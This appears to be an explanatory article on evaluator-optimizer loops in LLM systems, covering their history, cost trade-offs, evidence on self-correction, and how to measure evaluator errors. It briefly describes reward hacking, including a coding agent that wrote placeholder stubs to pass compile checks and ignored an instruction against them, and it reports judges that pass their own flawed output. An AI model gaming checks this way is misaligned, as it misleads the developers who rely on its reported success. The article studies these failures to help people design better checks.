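# Evaluator-optimizer loops in LLM systems: how long they run, and when an output that passes is still wrong

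## What an evaluator-optimizer loop is

An evaluator-optimizer loop is a computer program that alternates between producing a draft and checking it. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes the draft. A set of automatic tests, another program, or a second call to a language model then accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model revises the draft, usually with the reasons for the rejection added to its instructions, and the check runs again. The loop ends when a draft passes the check or the run reaches a limit.

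An evaluator-optimizer loop uses software to read a language model's answers and tell the model what is wrong with them, as chatbot users do by hand. A language model receives text, called a prompt, and returns text. Nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program copies it into the next prompt, so improving a poor paragraph requires another call with both the paragraph and a criticism of it in the prompt.

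The *generator* is the model, or the larger system built on it, that writes and revises the output. The *evaluator* is whatever accepts or rejects a draft. A *round* is one generation followed by one evaluation. The *stopping rule* is the condition that ends the loop, and a *cap* is a fixed limit on rounds, time, money or tokens (the fragments of words that providers count to bill for text).

### The pattern in code

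Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a small working version of the loop in December 2024 in its "cookbook", a collection of sample programs. *Evaluator optimizer* (2024) consists of three short Python functions and an example task.

The function `generate` takes standing instructions for the writer, the task, and an optional block of context. It joins these into one prompt and sends it to the model. Under the instructions, the model should put tags around its "thoughts" (about the task and how it plans to improve) and around its actual response, so that the function can extract each one. On the first call, the context is empty.

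The function `evaluate` combines the original task and the current draft with a different set of instructions, then extracts a verdict and feedback from the model's reply. The example instructions allow the verdicts PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT and FAIL, and tell the model to evaluate the draft without attempting the task itself. Both functions call the model through the same helper, so the same model writes and evaluates the drafts, under different instructions.

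The function `loop` ties these together. Without its bookkeeping it comes to this:

```
draft = generate(task)
repeat forever:
    verdict, feedback = evaluate(task, draft)
    if verdict is exactly "PASS": hand back draft and stop
    draft = generate(task, every earlier draft, latest feedback)
```

In the original, the second line is `while True`, which in Python repeats the code beneath it until something in that code exits the loop. Here, only a verdict of PASS does that. The function has no limit on iterations, time or budget, so unless it crashes or someone stops it, it runs until the evaluator approves. The comparison is exact, so a verdict of "Pass" would trigger another round. NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT and FAIL both lead to another draft, so the evaluator has no way to report that a task is hopeless.

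Each new drafting call receives all the earlier attempts, so the prompt grows with every round, but it receives only the most recent feedback. An objection from round two is gone by round four, so the generator can undo the repair without seeing why it was made. The evaluator's prompt contains only the task and the current draft. Without a record of its earlier verdicts, the evaluator can object in round three to something it accepted in round two.

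This is teaching code, and few engineers would put the loop into service without a cap on iterations. Its sample task is a small data structure, which already takes a second draft in the run that Anthropic prints with the code. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) describes the same pattern as continuing until the output reaches a quality threshold or the loop reaches a maximum number of iterations. Without that maximum, as in this code, the loop runs until a language model writes one particular word.

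### Where the pattern came from

The idea is older than the name. Two papers of March 2023 already contain all the parts.

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, using a separate prompt for each step and no additional training. They prompted the model to name a concrete change in its criticism and point to the phrase that needed it. The loop could stop after a set number of iterations or when the program found a stop signal in the model's feedback, and their tests allowed at most four iterations. Unlike the one in Anthropic's later sample, their rewriting prompt included all earlier drafts and feedback, so that the model could avoid repeating its mistakes. The method improved results on most of the seven kinds of task they tried but did almost nothing for mathematics.

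Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, instead divided the work among three components. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. The cycle repeats until the Evaluator scores the result as correct. The type of Evaluator depended on the task. For questions with known answers, it compared the result with the known answer. For household chores in a text-based game, the team tried both a hand-written rule and a language model. For programming, they used tests that the model had written itself. They usually kept only the last one to three pieces of advice because prompts had a maximum length.

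Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang named the evaluator-optimizer workflow in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), as one of five common ways of combining calls to language models. Anthropic's cookbook includes code that illustrates it.

A cruder relative turned up in mid-2025. Geoffrey Huntley, a programmer, took a coding agent (a program in which a language model reads and edits files and runs commands) and put it inside one line of shell script:

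```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line feeds a file of instructions to the agent, waits for the agent to finish, and feeds it the same file again, forever. Huntley named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. The script has no evaluator of its own. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley instructs the agent to run the tests for the code it has just changed during each pass, and he advises adding other tools that can reject bad code, such as type checkers and security scanners. Each pass starts with a fresh prompt, so the only memory is what the agent has left in the files. A person has to step in when the to-do list runs out or the agent strays from the task.

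PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) links Huntley's script to the commands that the large vendors built the following spring. According to Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), OpenAI shipped a `/goal` command for its coding agent Codex on 30 April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code got a command of the same name in May. The user states the desired end state once, and the agent works towards it over many turns. In Claude Code, a separate model checks the condition after each turn, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that a goal should also cover how to check success and what must stay intact along the way.

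The term "loop engineering", which caught on in 2026, covers more than evaluator-optimizer loops. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until a stop condition is met. This includes a prompt that reruns every five minutes to look for new comments on a piece of code, which is not an evaluator-optimizer loop because it restarts on schedule however good the last attempt was. The goal commands are evaluator-optimizer loops because a verdict on the work so far determines whether there is another turn.

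### Fixed structure, unknown length

In *Building effective agents*, a blog post about the Anthropic article of the same name, Willison complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. He praises the article for defining the term. Schluntz and Zhang, who wrote the article, call a system a *workflow* if its models and tools follow paths that a programmer coded in advance, and an *agent* if the model directs its own process and chooses its tools as it goes.

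By that definition, the cookbook program is a workflow, because a programmer wrote every step and the model can't skip the check or add a step between the check and the redraft. Most workflows of this kind have a known length. One of Anthropic's examples, a chain that writes marketing copy and then translates it, always makes two calls, so its cost can be estimated in advance. An evaluator-optimizer loop has no known length because its exit depends on the evaluator's verdict on a draft that hasn't been written yet, so the same code may finish after one round or thirty.

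This makes the loop an unusual workflow. According to Anthropic's 2026 guide, a fully autonomous agent decides for itself which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. In an evaluator-optimizer loop with a model as judge, the programmer sets the order of the steps, but a model still determines when they end. The 2024 article recommends setting a maximum number of iterations in its passage on agents but not in its passage on this workflow, although both need the limit equally.

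A workflow can also contain an agent. Under a goal command, the generator is an agent that may read dozens of files and run many commands in a single turn, while the outer cycle of turn and check stays fixed. The length of such a run is uncertain because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds it will take or how much work each round will involve.

### Passing the check and doing the job

So far we have treated accepted outputs as good ones. But an evaluator can easily accept a bad output or reject a good one, and the terms for these errors are easier to learn from an example more familiar than software.

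A parent tells a child to tidy a bedroom, then checks from the doorway whether the floor is clear. If it isn't, the child tries again. The *requirement* is a tidy room. The clear floor is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the requirement. It is a reasonable proxy because rooms with clear floors are usually tidy, and opening every drawer takes time. Suppose the child puts everything away and leaves a guitar on its stand in the middle of the carpet, where it belongs. The parent sees something on the floor and sends the child back. This is a *false reject*, where work that meets the requirement fails the check. If the child instead pushes the mess under the bed and the parent approves the room, the result is a *false accept*, because work that does not meet the requirement has passed.

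Pushing the mess under the bed is also an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy without meeting the requirement. Reward hacking need not be deliberate. A small child who hides the mess may honestly believe that "tidy" means a clear floor.

Huntley saw this in software. His agent kept producing placeholder code, minimal stubs in place of full implementations. He wrote that the models had been trained to seek a reward for code that compiles. This is a practitioner's guess about the cause, though the symptom fits the definition well enough. He added an instruction in capital letters forbidding placeholders and, when the agent ignored it, ran more loops to find them.

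A false reject adds another round to the loop, and may lose a good draft if the revision makes it worse. A false accept ends the run, so no later round can correct the error. For this reason, Shinn and colleagues preferred that the tests a model writes for itself sometimes fail correct code rather than pass wrong code. The agent may still realize that a test is at fault and leave the code alone, but if wrong code passes, the agent submits it as the final answer. This preference has a limit, because an evaluator that rejects every draft will keep a loop with no cap running forever without returning an answer.

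Goodhart's law underlies all this: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about the statistics governments use to steer monetary policy. *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (Hoskin, 1996) extended the idea to every measure that becomes a target, and the usual wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities.

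Unlike a test run once on finished work, the evaluator in a loop is a target as well as a measure. Its feedback goes into the next prompt and steers the next draft towards a better verdict. Over repeated rounds, that feedback also reveals what the evaluator checks.

Reading the code therefore isn't enough to determine how long such a loop will run or what a PASS proves about the draft it returns.

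## Deciding whether a loop is worth running

The money spent on a loop's checks and revisions could instead pay for several independent drafts, from which a program or a model picks one, or for a single draft from a more expensive model. A loop is worth running only if it improves the output more than either alternative would at the same price.

Anthropic's 2024 article on agents gives two signs that a task suits the loop. The model's answers get demonstrably better when a person puts feedback into words, and the model can supply that kind of feedback itself. One example is literary translation, where a first version may miss nuances that a critic would catch. Anthropic's 2026 guide advises against the loop when first drafts are already good enough, users need an immediate reply, or the criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently. It also recommends using an ordinary program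 instead if one can do the checking, such as a linter (a tool that flags breaches of coding style).

### A pilot at equal cost

A developer can look for both signs on a small sample of real tasks, say fifty. The model drafts an answer to each, someone who knows the work comments on the drafts, and the model revises them. If the revised drafts are no better, there is no point in building an evaluator, because even good feedback doesn't help. If they are better, the developer has the model revise the same first drafts again, this time using its own comments.

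The sample should include tasks where the first draft was already right, because revision can also ruin a good draft. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, set out the sum. Let *p* be the share of first drafts that are right, *r* the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and *d* the share of right drafts that it spoils. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × *d*

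Revision raises accuracy only if *p*, the share of first drafts that are right, is below *r* / (*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of wrong drafts it repairs and *d* is the share of right drafts it spoils. If it repairs 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of right ones, the break-even point is about 86%. Accuracy then rises by 9 percentage points when 60% of first drafts are right, but falls by 1.5 points when 90% are right, because there are few wrong drafts left to repair and many right ones to spoil. A loop that used to help can therefore lower accuracy after a switch to a model that writes better first drafts, unless that model is also better at revising.

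Next, the developer runs three designs on the same tasks: one draft, several independent drafts with a selection step, and the loop. The loop should go first, because its cost is unknown until it finishes, and the developer can then choose the number of independent drafts to match that cost. The total should include every call, checks as well as drafts, and the earlier drafts that the model rereads. For example, if a draft costs 1 cent, a check half a cent, and a revision 1.5 cents because of its longer prompt, a loop that revises once and checks twice costs 3.5 cents. The same amount would buy three independent drafts and a half-cent call to choose between them. The single draft costs less than either, so the developer can keep it as a baseline or spend the difference on longer reasoning or a stronger model.

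All three designs need the same *held-out check*, a test or review of the same requirement. The generator never sees this check, and the loop never uses its results. The check should grade only the draft that the design would return to the user, because a loop can produce a good draft in round two and still return a bad one from round four.

Testing on fifty tasks will reveal only large differences between two designs. The informative tasks are those where one design succeeds and the other fails. If the designs were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and six tosses all land the same way about 3% of the time. Six wins and no losses for the loop is therefore decent evidence that it is better, but six wins and four losses is hardly any evidence.

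### Revision without outside information

Revision may help less in practice than it seemed to in early 2023, when, after Self-Refine, it looked like an easy way to improve almost anything except mathematics. In some of Reflexion's tests, the Evaluator used known answers. Someone who already has the answer doesn't need the loop, so those tests measure what a model can do with a perfect check.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed that help in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They studied what they call intrinsic self-correction, where a model tries to correct its answer using only its own abilities. The models struggled to do this on reasoning tasks, and sometimes their answers got worse.

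Those models date from 2023. Many later ones are "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working, often with checks and revisions, before they answer. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models, many of them reasoning models, on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if a separate model, GPT-4.1, judged that it met all of them. The models had up to five turns.

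The models improved little when they had to find their own faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored highest, went from passing 29.5% of problems to 31.3%, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 8.1% to 7.9%, and its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn, so it did little rechecking. Law was a partial exception, with Claude Opus 4.1 gaining 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 5.0.

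When the models received a list of the criteria they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's reached 94.7%. These figures overstate how well a loop would do in ordinary use, where the evaluator has no reference answer. Here, the feedback came from the same checklist that determined the score, and Lee and colleagues had built most of the checklists with the help of reference answers. Still, the models were able to fix their answers once they knew what they had missed.

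A further test with two models supports this. The models received the whole checklist when they revised, with no indication of which items they had failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8%. Much of what a critic would have added was a statement of what a good answer contains. The models got the checklist only at the second turn, so we don't know how much it would have helped in the first prompt, where it costs almost nothing. In a pilot, every design should get the full criteria from the start. Otherwise the loop may score higher merely because its evaluator's prompt is better than its generator's.

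The newest evidence is no more favourable to self-criticism. Yang and colleagues gave two inexpensive models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next, one chance to criticise and revise their answers to 60 mathematics problems and 100 programming problems. If the critique ended in a PASS, the model kept its first answer. Over those 320 attempts, revision turned one wrong answer into a right one and one right answer into a wrong one. Two other results changed because a model had returned an empty answer before or after revising. Flash had little room to improve in programming, where 99 of its 100 first answers were right, but Qwen3-Next had more room and still got 76 right both with and without revision.

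In a separate test, the models did tasks in apps and reviewed their own progress after every two steps. Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks without the reviews and 55 with them. An unnecessary correction does more damage in an app than in an essay, because the agent may already have acted on it.

### Why a failing test helps more than a second opinion

People who proofread their own essays will catch a missing word, but they need to look up a date to discover that they have always had it wrong.

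A language model that reviews its own draft has little new information to work with, because the second call has the same training and nearly the same text in front of it. If the model learned the wrong date in training, it will probably accept that date when it reviews the draft. A compiler error may identify the line that failed, a failing test shows the output the code produced, and a retrieved document can contain the right date. Each adds information to the next prompt that was in neither the model nor the draft.

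Self-review can still work where checking is easier than writing. For example, counting the lines of a sonnet is easier than writing a good one. But a reasoning model has often made the easy checks before it returns its first draft, which may be why another round of self-criticism adds so little.

Even telling a model only whether its answer is correct can help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested six leading models that could submit answers repeatedly. In one condition, the models learned only that their answer had been saved. In the other, they learned whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, repeated submission added 9.3 points without the verdict and 25.2 with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems,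 the gains were 12.7 and 16.0 points. The verdict made no significant difference on three other benchmarks. In two of those three, the models could run code as they worked, which already gave them a lot of outside information.

The gains without a verdict are also larger than a user would see, because the study counted a problem as solved if any submission was right. When McFadyen and colleagues rescored those runs by their first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often revised a good answer into a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it.

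### Revising or starting again

A program can use outside information to choose between independent drafts rather than to guide a revision. For short, self-contained problems, this often works better.

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 competition mathematics problems and 167 programming problems, using several models from 2025. In parallel sampling, the model answered each problem several times from scratch, then a majority vote selected the mathematics answer and test results selected the program. In sequential sampling, the model was given its earlier work and tried again, up to eight times. Parallel sampling did better in both subjects, and in programming it did so even when the sequential method fed the errors from failed tests back to the model.

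Gu and colleagues then looked for the reason. To check whether voting and selection gave parallel drafts an unfair advantage, they applied the same selection to the sequential drafts, which narrowed the gap in programming but didn't close it. To check whether longer prompts distracted the model, they put up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code in front of fresh problems, and accuracy hardly changed. The remaining explanation was that the model stopped exploring. With its old answer in the prompt, it reasoned for less time and wrote much the same thing again. An error message can show that an approach is wrong without suggesting a better one. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the same test repeatedly, and its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts contained identical code.

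The comparison matched the number of answers but not the compute used to produce them. The later sequential attempts involved less thinking and so probably used less compute, which means the result somewhat overstates the case for parallel drafts.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, matched the token budgets and found the opposite. Across five open models and three sets of math and science questions, building on earlier attempts beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was 76.7% against 30.0%. But they limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is very little for a hard competition problem. A model that reached the limit could continue its work in the next sequential attempt, whereas a parallel attempt had to start over. Neither team tested this explanation, but it would account for much of the disagreement.

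A second attempt is worth running only once each attempt has enough tokens to make progress. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The ten short runs did better on Humanity's Last Exam once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens, but on SWE-Bench Pro they needed at least 23 million. At the largest budget, the short runs solved 60.6% of the exam questions against 41.7% for the long run, but only 70.1% of the software problems against 67.3%. These figures count the ten runs as a success if any one of them was right, so having to select one answer could easily erase the smaller advantage. The benefit of splitting the budget also tended to shrink with newer models.

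Choosing among several outputs can go wrong too. Yang and colleagues had five inexpensive models each write three programs for each of 100 problems, and at least one of the three was right in 457 of the 500 cases. When the same model read all three and picked one, it submitted a right answer in 376 cases, fewer than the 419 the models got right with a single attempt. It often failed to return a choice, and using the first usable program in those cases would have raised the total to 437. Keeping the program that passed the most sample cases published with the problem gave 453 right answers and cost 12 to 49% less, because it needed no judge.

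Using a stronger model may make a loop unnecessary. Answering once, Flash got 46 of the 60 mathematics problems right for 5.1 cents at peak rates. Criticism and revision raised that to 48 for 9.6 cents, and three answers with a judge raised it to 52 for 17.6 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, got 57 right for 10.3 cents. Flash didn't need a loop for the programming problems, where it got 99 out of 100 right for 1.3 cents.

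### Which design to try first

The table is a starting point for a pilot. None of these experiments tested factual research, style rules or quick replies, so those rows rest on Anthropic's advice and the reasoning above.

| Type of task | Available feedback | Recommended design |
|---|---|---|
| Short, self-contained program | Tests or sample cases | Several independent drafts; keep the one that passes most. Revise only if none passes. |
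| Long repair job in a large codebase | Compiler errors, failing tests | One long run that feeds the errors back. Start afresh if it keeps producing the same code. |
| Mathematics or another problem with a short final answer | None | One answer from the strongest affordable model, or several answers and a vote. |
| Report or legal answer with explicit criteria | A reliable list of the criteria missed | Put the criteria in the first prompt, then loop on whatever is still missing. |
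| Writing judged by taste | The same model's opinion | One draft. Loop only if the pilot shows a gain. |
| Factual research | Retrieved documents | Loop, with a new search in each round. |
| Actions in live apps that nobody can undo | Responses from the apps | One run, without routine self-review. |
| Code style or file format | A linter or other fixed program | Run the program; no model as evaluator. |
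| Live chat or simple classification | Any | One draft. |

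## Choosing the check and measuring its errors

When a pilot favours a loop, the developer still has to choose an evaluator to accept or reject the drafts. Evaluators differ in price, but they differ more in what they can observe, which limits the faults they can catch.

| Evaluator | Observes | Cannot observe | Cost | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether each step follows from fixed rules | Whether the formal statement is the one the user meant | Cheap to run; translating the problem takes expertise | Few errors, mostly false accepts of the wrong statement |
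| Compiler or type checker | Whether the code is well formed | What the code does | Almost nothing | False accepts |
| Test suite | Results on the inputs it tries | All other inputs | Cheap to run, slow to write | False accepts if it tries too little, false rejects if it fixes needless details |
| Numerical score, such as speed | One quantity | Whatever the generator gave up to improve it | From seconds to hours of computing | False accepts |
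| Language-model judge with a rubric (a list of criteria) | The draft, and anything else in its prompt | What happens when the code runs; facts it never learned | One or more model calls per round | Either, depending on the model and the wording |

A proof checker comes closest to a perfect evaluator. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. According to Koren's *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof count a proof only if the kernel certifies it. Persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel. But if someone drops a condition while translating the problem into Lean, the kernel will certify a valid proof of a different theorem.

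Language models are easier to fool. Koren cites a benchmark of false theorems on which the strongest model still produced confident "proofs" about 29% of the time. In economic theory, his field, researchers have formalized few of the concepts, so he had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results and OpenAI's Codex try to refute them. In his one worked example, the two models caught three of their own false claims. The document from a single careful pass by one model was the most polished but had been checked the least.

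A numerical score needs a threshold for acceptance, and it covers only what it measures. For example, timing a program won't reveal that it sorts a list in half the time because it drops the duplicates.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can reject correct code as well as miss bugs. In 2026, OpenAI audited two well-known collections of programming problems and found many tests that reject correct code.

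SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem, writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the tasks.

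In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required a particular implementation. The original fix for one problem in Pylint, a linter, included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import it by name, though the description never mentions it, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour outside the description. One change to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three separate issues with the same function, and the tests cover all three even though the description covers only one.

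OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. Still, at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are flawed, even though three experts vetted each one when OpenAI put the set together in 2024.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and classed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. McFadyen and colleagues took their software problems from SWE-Bench Pro, so some of the failures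 they counted may have been correct fixes that faulty tests rejected.

In a loop, the generator usually gets the error messages. It could see the missing name `get_annotation` in one and add the function, which would take another round. With the SymPy tests, it would change behaviour that nobody had asked it to change.

A developer can look for false rejects by running the tests on several correct programs written by different people. To find false accepts, the developer can add small bugs to a correct program, one at a time, and see whether the tests still pass.

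### How a judge spoiled a working stack

A language-model judge's feedback can also include requirements that aren't in the task, as in the run Anthropic prints with its cookbook code. The task is to write a stack, a collection where items are added and removed only at the top. It needs three operations: `push(x)` adds an item, `pop()` removes the top one, and `getMin()` returns the smallest. All three must be "O(1)", meaning they take about the same time however many items the stack holds.

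The first draft keeps a second stack of minimums, with the current minimum always on top, and it works. The judge rated the core algorithm correct and efficient but returned NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT. Its feedback requested exceptions for calls to `pop` or `getMin` on an empty stack, more type hints, documentation, and some handling of invalid input types. It also mistakenly listed a return type of None for `pop` as a needed change, though the draft already had it.

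The second draft adds the exceptions, the labels and the documentation, and it rejects any input that isn't an integer, which the task never asked for. The first draft labelled `x` as an integer, but Python doesn't enforce such labels, so the code would have worked on prices or words. A user who wanted the lowest price in a stack could have used the first draft but not the second. The new check still accepts True and False, which Python treats as integers. Many Python programmers would expect `pop` to return the item it removes, but neither version does, and the judge never mentioned this. The printed run stops at the second draft, before another verdict.

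Much of this comes from the evaluator's instructions, which list correctness, time complexity, and "style and best practices", and allow a PASS only if the model has "no further suggestions for improvements". A capable reviewer can nearly always suggest something, and each revision gives it more to comment on. Once the draft raises an exception, for example, the reviewer can ask for a clearer error message. The loop could therefore continue long after the code works.

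The same wording makes every suggestion compulsory. The generator receives bugs and preferences in one list, without distinguishing them, and the loop can't end until the judge returns no suggestions.

### Rewriting the prompt as questions

A safer prompt asks separate questions about the task:

```
Answer YES or NO to each question.
1. Does push(x) put x on top of the stack?
2. Does pop() remove the top item and nothing else?
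3. Does getMin() return the smallest item and leave the stack as it was?
4. Does each operation take constant time, however large the stack is?
5. Does the code accept every kind of input that the task allows?
```

For each NO, quote the part of the task that the code breaks
and give a sequence of calls that shows the failure.
Put any other remarks under NOTES. They do not affect the answers.
```

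The surrounding program, rather than the model, computes the verdict, which is PASS when all five answers are YES. The program leaves the notes out of the generator's next prompt, so a remark about documentation can reach the developer without changing the code. If the developer cares what happens when the stack is empty, both the task and the questions should specify the required behavior. Ordinary tests could check most of the items on this list without a judge. One test might push 3 and then 1, check that `getMin` returns 1, then call `pop` and check that `getMin` returns 3.

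Explicit criteria can greatly improve a judge's agreement with human experts. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, the correlation between the two sets of grades rose from 0.204 to 0.627 when the judge had a rubric.

Revising a rubric until judges agree with one another may not bring their ratings closer to those of experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement within a panel of judges. On a benchmark of summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change.

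Asking a judge for explanations can also make it reject more correct work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested whether five models could tell if code met its requirement, using more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. On the HumanEval tasks, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, but 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair any fault. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, the rate rose from 26.2% to 36.0%. Its false accepts, the buggy programs it passed, fell from 2.4% to 0.6%, so the longer prompt made it stricter rather than more accurate.

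Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these false rejects. In 14.1%, the model had invented a requirement, much as the judge did with the stack. In 48.2%, it claimed there was a flaw in the logic, often without giving a checkable example. They suggest making the model cite the requirement and give a counterexample, as the prompt above does, though they did not test this. Asking for reasons may itself cause false rejects, so a program can ask for only the answers first, then ask for reasons in a separate call after a NO.

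An evaluator can correctly reject an output and still give inaccurate feedback. When GPT-4o and Claude correctly rejected buggy code, they described the symptom accurately at least 92% of the time but identified the type of bug only 58% to 75% of the time. A failing sequence of calls is therefore safer to pass to the generator than a diagnosis.

### How closely judges match experts

Agreement between judges and experts varies with the field. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins. A security expert regraded a sample of the work under the same rubric, and the expert's scores were within one point of the judges' scores on 98% of the checkpoints. The judges were slightly stricter. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, a judge agreed with three legal experts on an average of 79.4% of the individual criteria.

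*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports each judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on criteria that an output meets and its accuracy on criteria that the output fails. The highest scores were 94.7% on research tasks and 89.4% on coding tasks.

Small errors on single criteria add up. Suppose a judge gets each criterion wrong 10% of the time, the errors are independent, and a draft must satisfy all ten criteria to pass. A flawless draft then passes only 35% of the time (0.9^10). A draft with one fault passes about 4% of the time, because the judge has to miss that fault and get the other nine criteria right. A long rubric therefore makes the evaluator stricter, and every minor criterion adds rounds to the loop.

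A poor judge can also have a high agreement figure if most outputs are good. Suppose an expert and a judge each reject 5 of 100 drafts, but only one draft is rejected by both. They agree on 92 drafts, yet the judge has passed four of the five drafts the expert rejected. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, is only 0.16 here (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which checks a judge on answers from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models, reports high agreement but low kappa on two labels, for the same reason. The legal judge in *LexRubric* had a kappa of 0.589.

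### Bias towards length and towards a model's own work

Judges used to favour long answers, but this bias has shrunk in some tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost none in any of 21 judges on a standard set of conversations, about a tenth of what studies of 2023-era models had reported. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. Both papers had judges compare two answers, whereas an evaluator in a loop usually sees one draft. A developer can test for the bias by adding filler to some drafts and checking whether the verdicts change.

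Self-preference matters more in a loop like the cookbook's, where one model writes and judges every draft. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge their own and one another's outputs against criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passed its tests. They could then count how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own code as with code from unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely, and a few models had no measurable bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, right 97% of the time, so its ratio compares rare errors. On a simpler benchmark with instructions such as "no commas", only two of the twelve models had a statistically clear bias.

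The obvious remedy for self-preference is a judge from a different family of models. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. They also found more self-preference on criteria that describe faults than on criteria that describe merits, at least in medical conversations. This is a reason to phrase each question so that YES is the good answer.

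A different judge still needs enough information. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) traced 37% of false accepts to bugs the judge missed and 32% to the judge not knowing that the code had to use particular elements of the surrounding program. Including the relevant parts of that program in the judge's prompt may prevent some of these errors.

### Combining checks

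Fixed programs should run first because they take little compute. The judge then evaluates only drafts that compile and pass the tests, and only on questions that no program can settle.

If a draft has to pass every check, false accepts fall and false rejects rise. Two checks that each pass 10% of bad drafts will together pass 1% only if their errors are unrelated. Two judges that miss the same errors could still pass nearly 10%.

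Developers can also use tests to overturn a judge's rejections. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the judge's proposed repair on the same tests. If the original passed and the repair changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. The average false-reject rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while false accepts rose slightly for four of the five models. The tests included the benchmark's own, which the correct programs were certain to pass, so a developer with less complete tests should expect a smaller gain.

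### Measuring the error rates

Before using an evaluator to control a loop, the developer should measure its errors with all its checks combined. Someone who knows the work labels a sample of outputs good or bad without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The outputs should come from the generator that the loop will use, on the kind of task it will face. First drafts from the pilot are a convenient source, and if nearly all of them are good, a weaker model can supply extra bad ones. Labelling can be inexpensive. In *LexRubric*, each expert cost about $1.50 per legal task.

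The evaluator then judges the same outputs, and the developer counts the two kinds of error separately:

false-accept rate = bad outputs that passed / all bad outputs

false-reject rate = good outputs that failed / all good outputs

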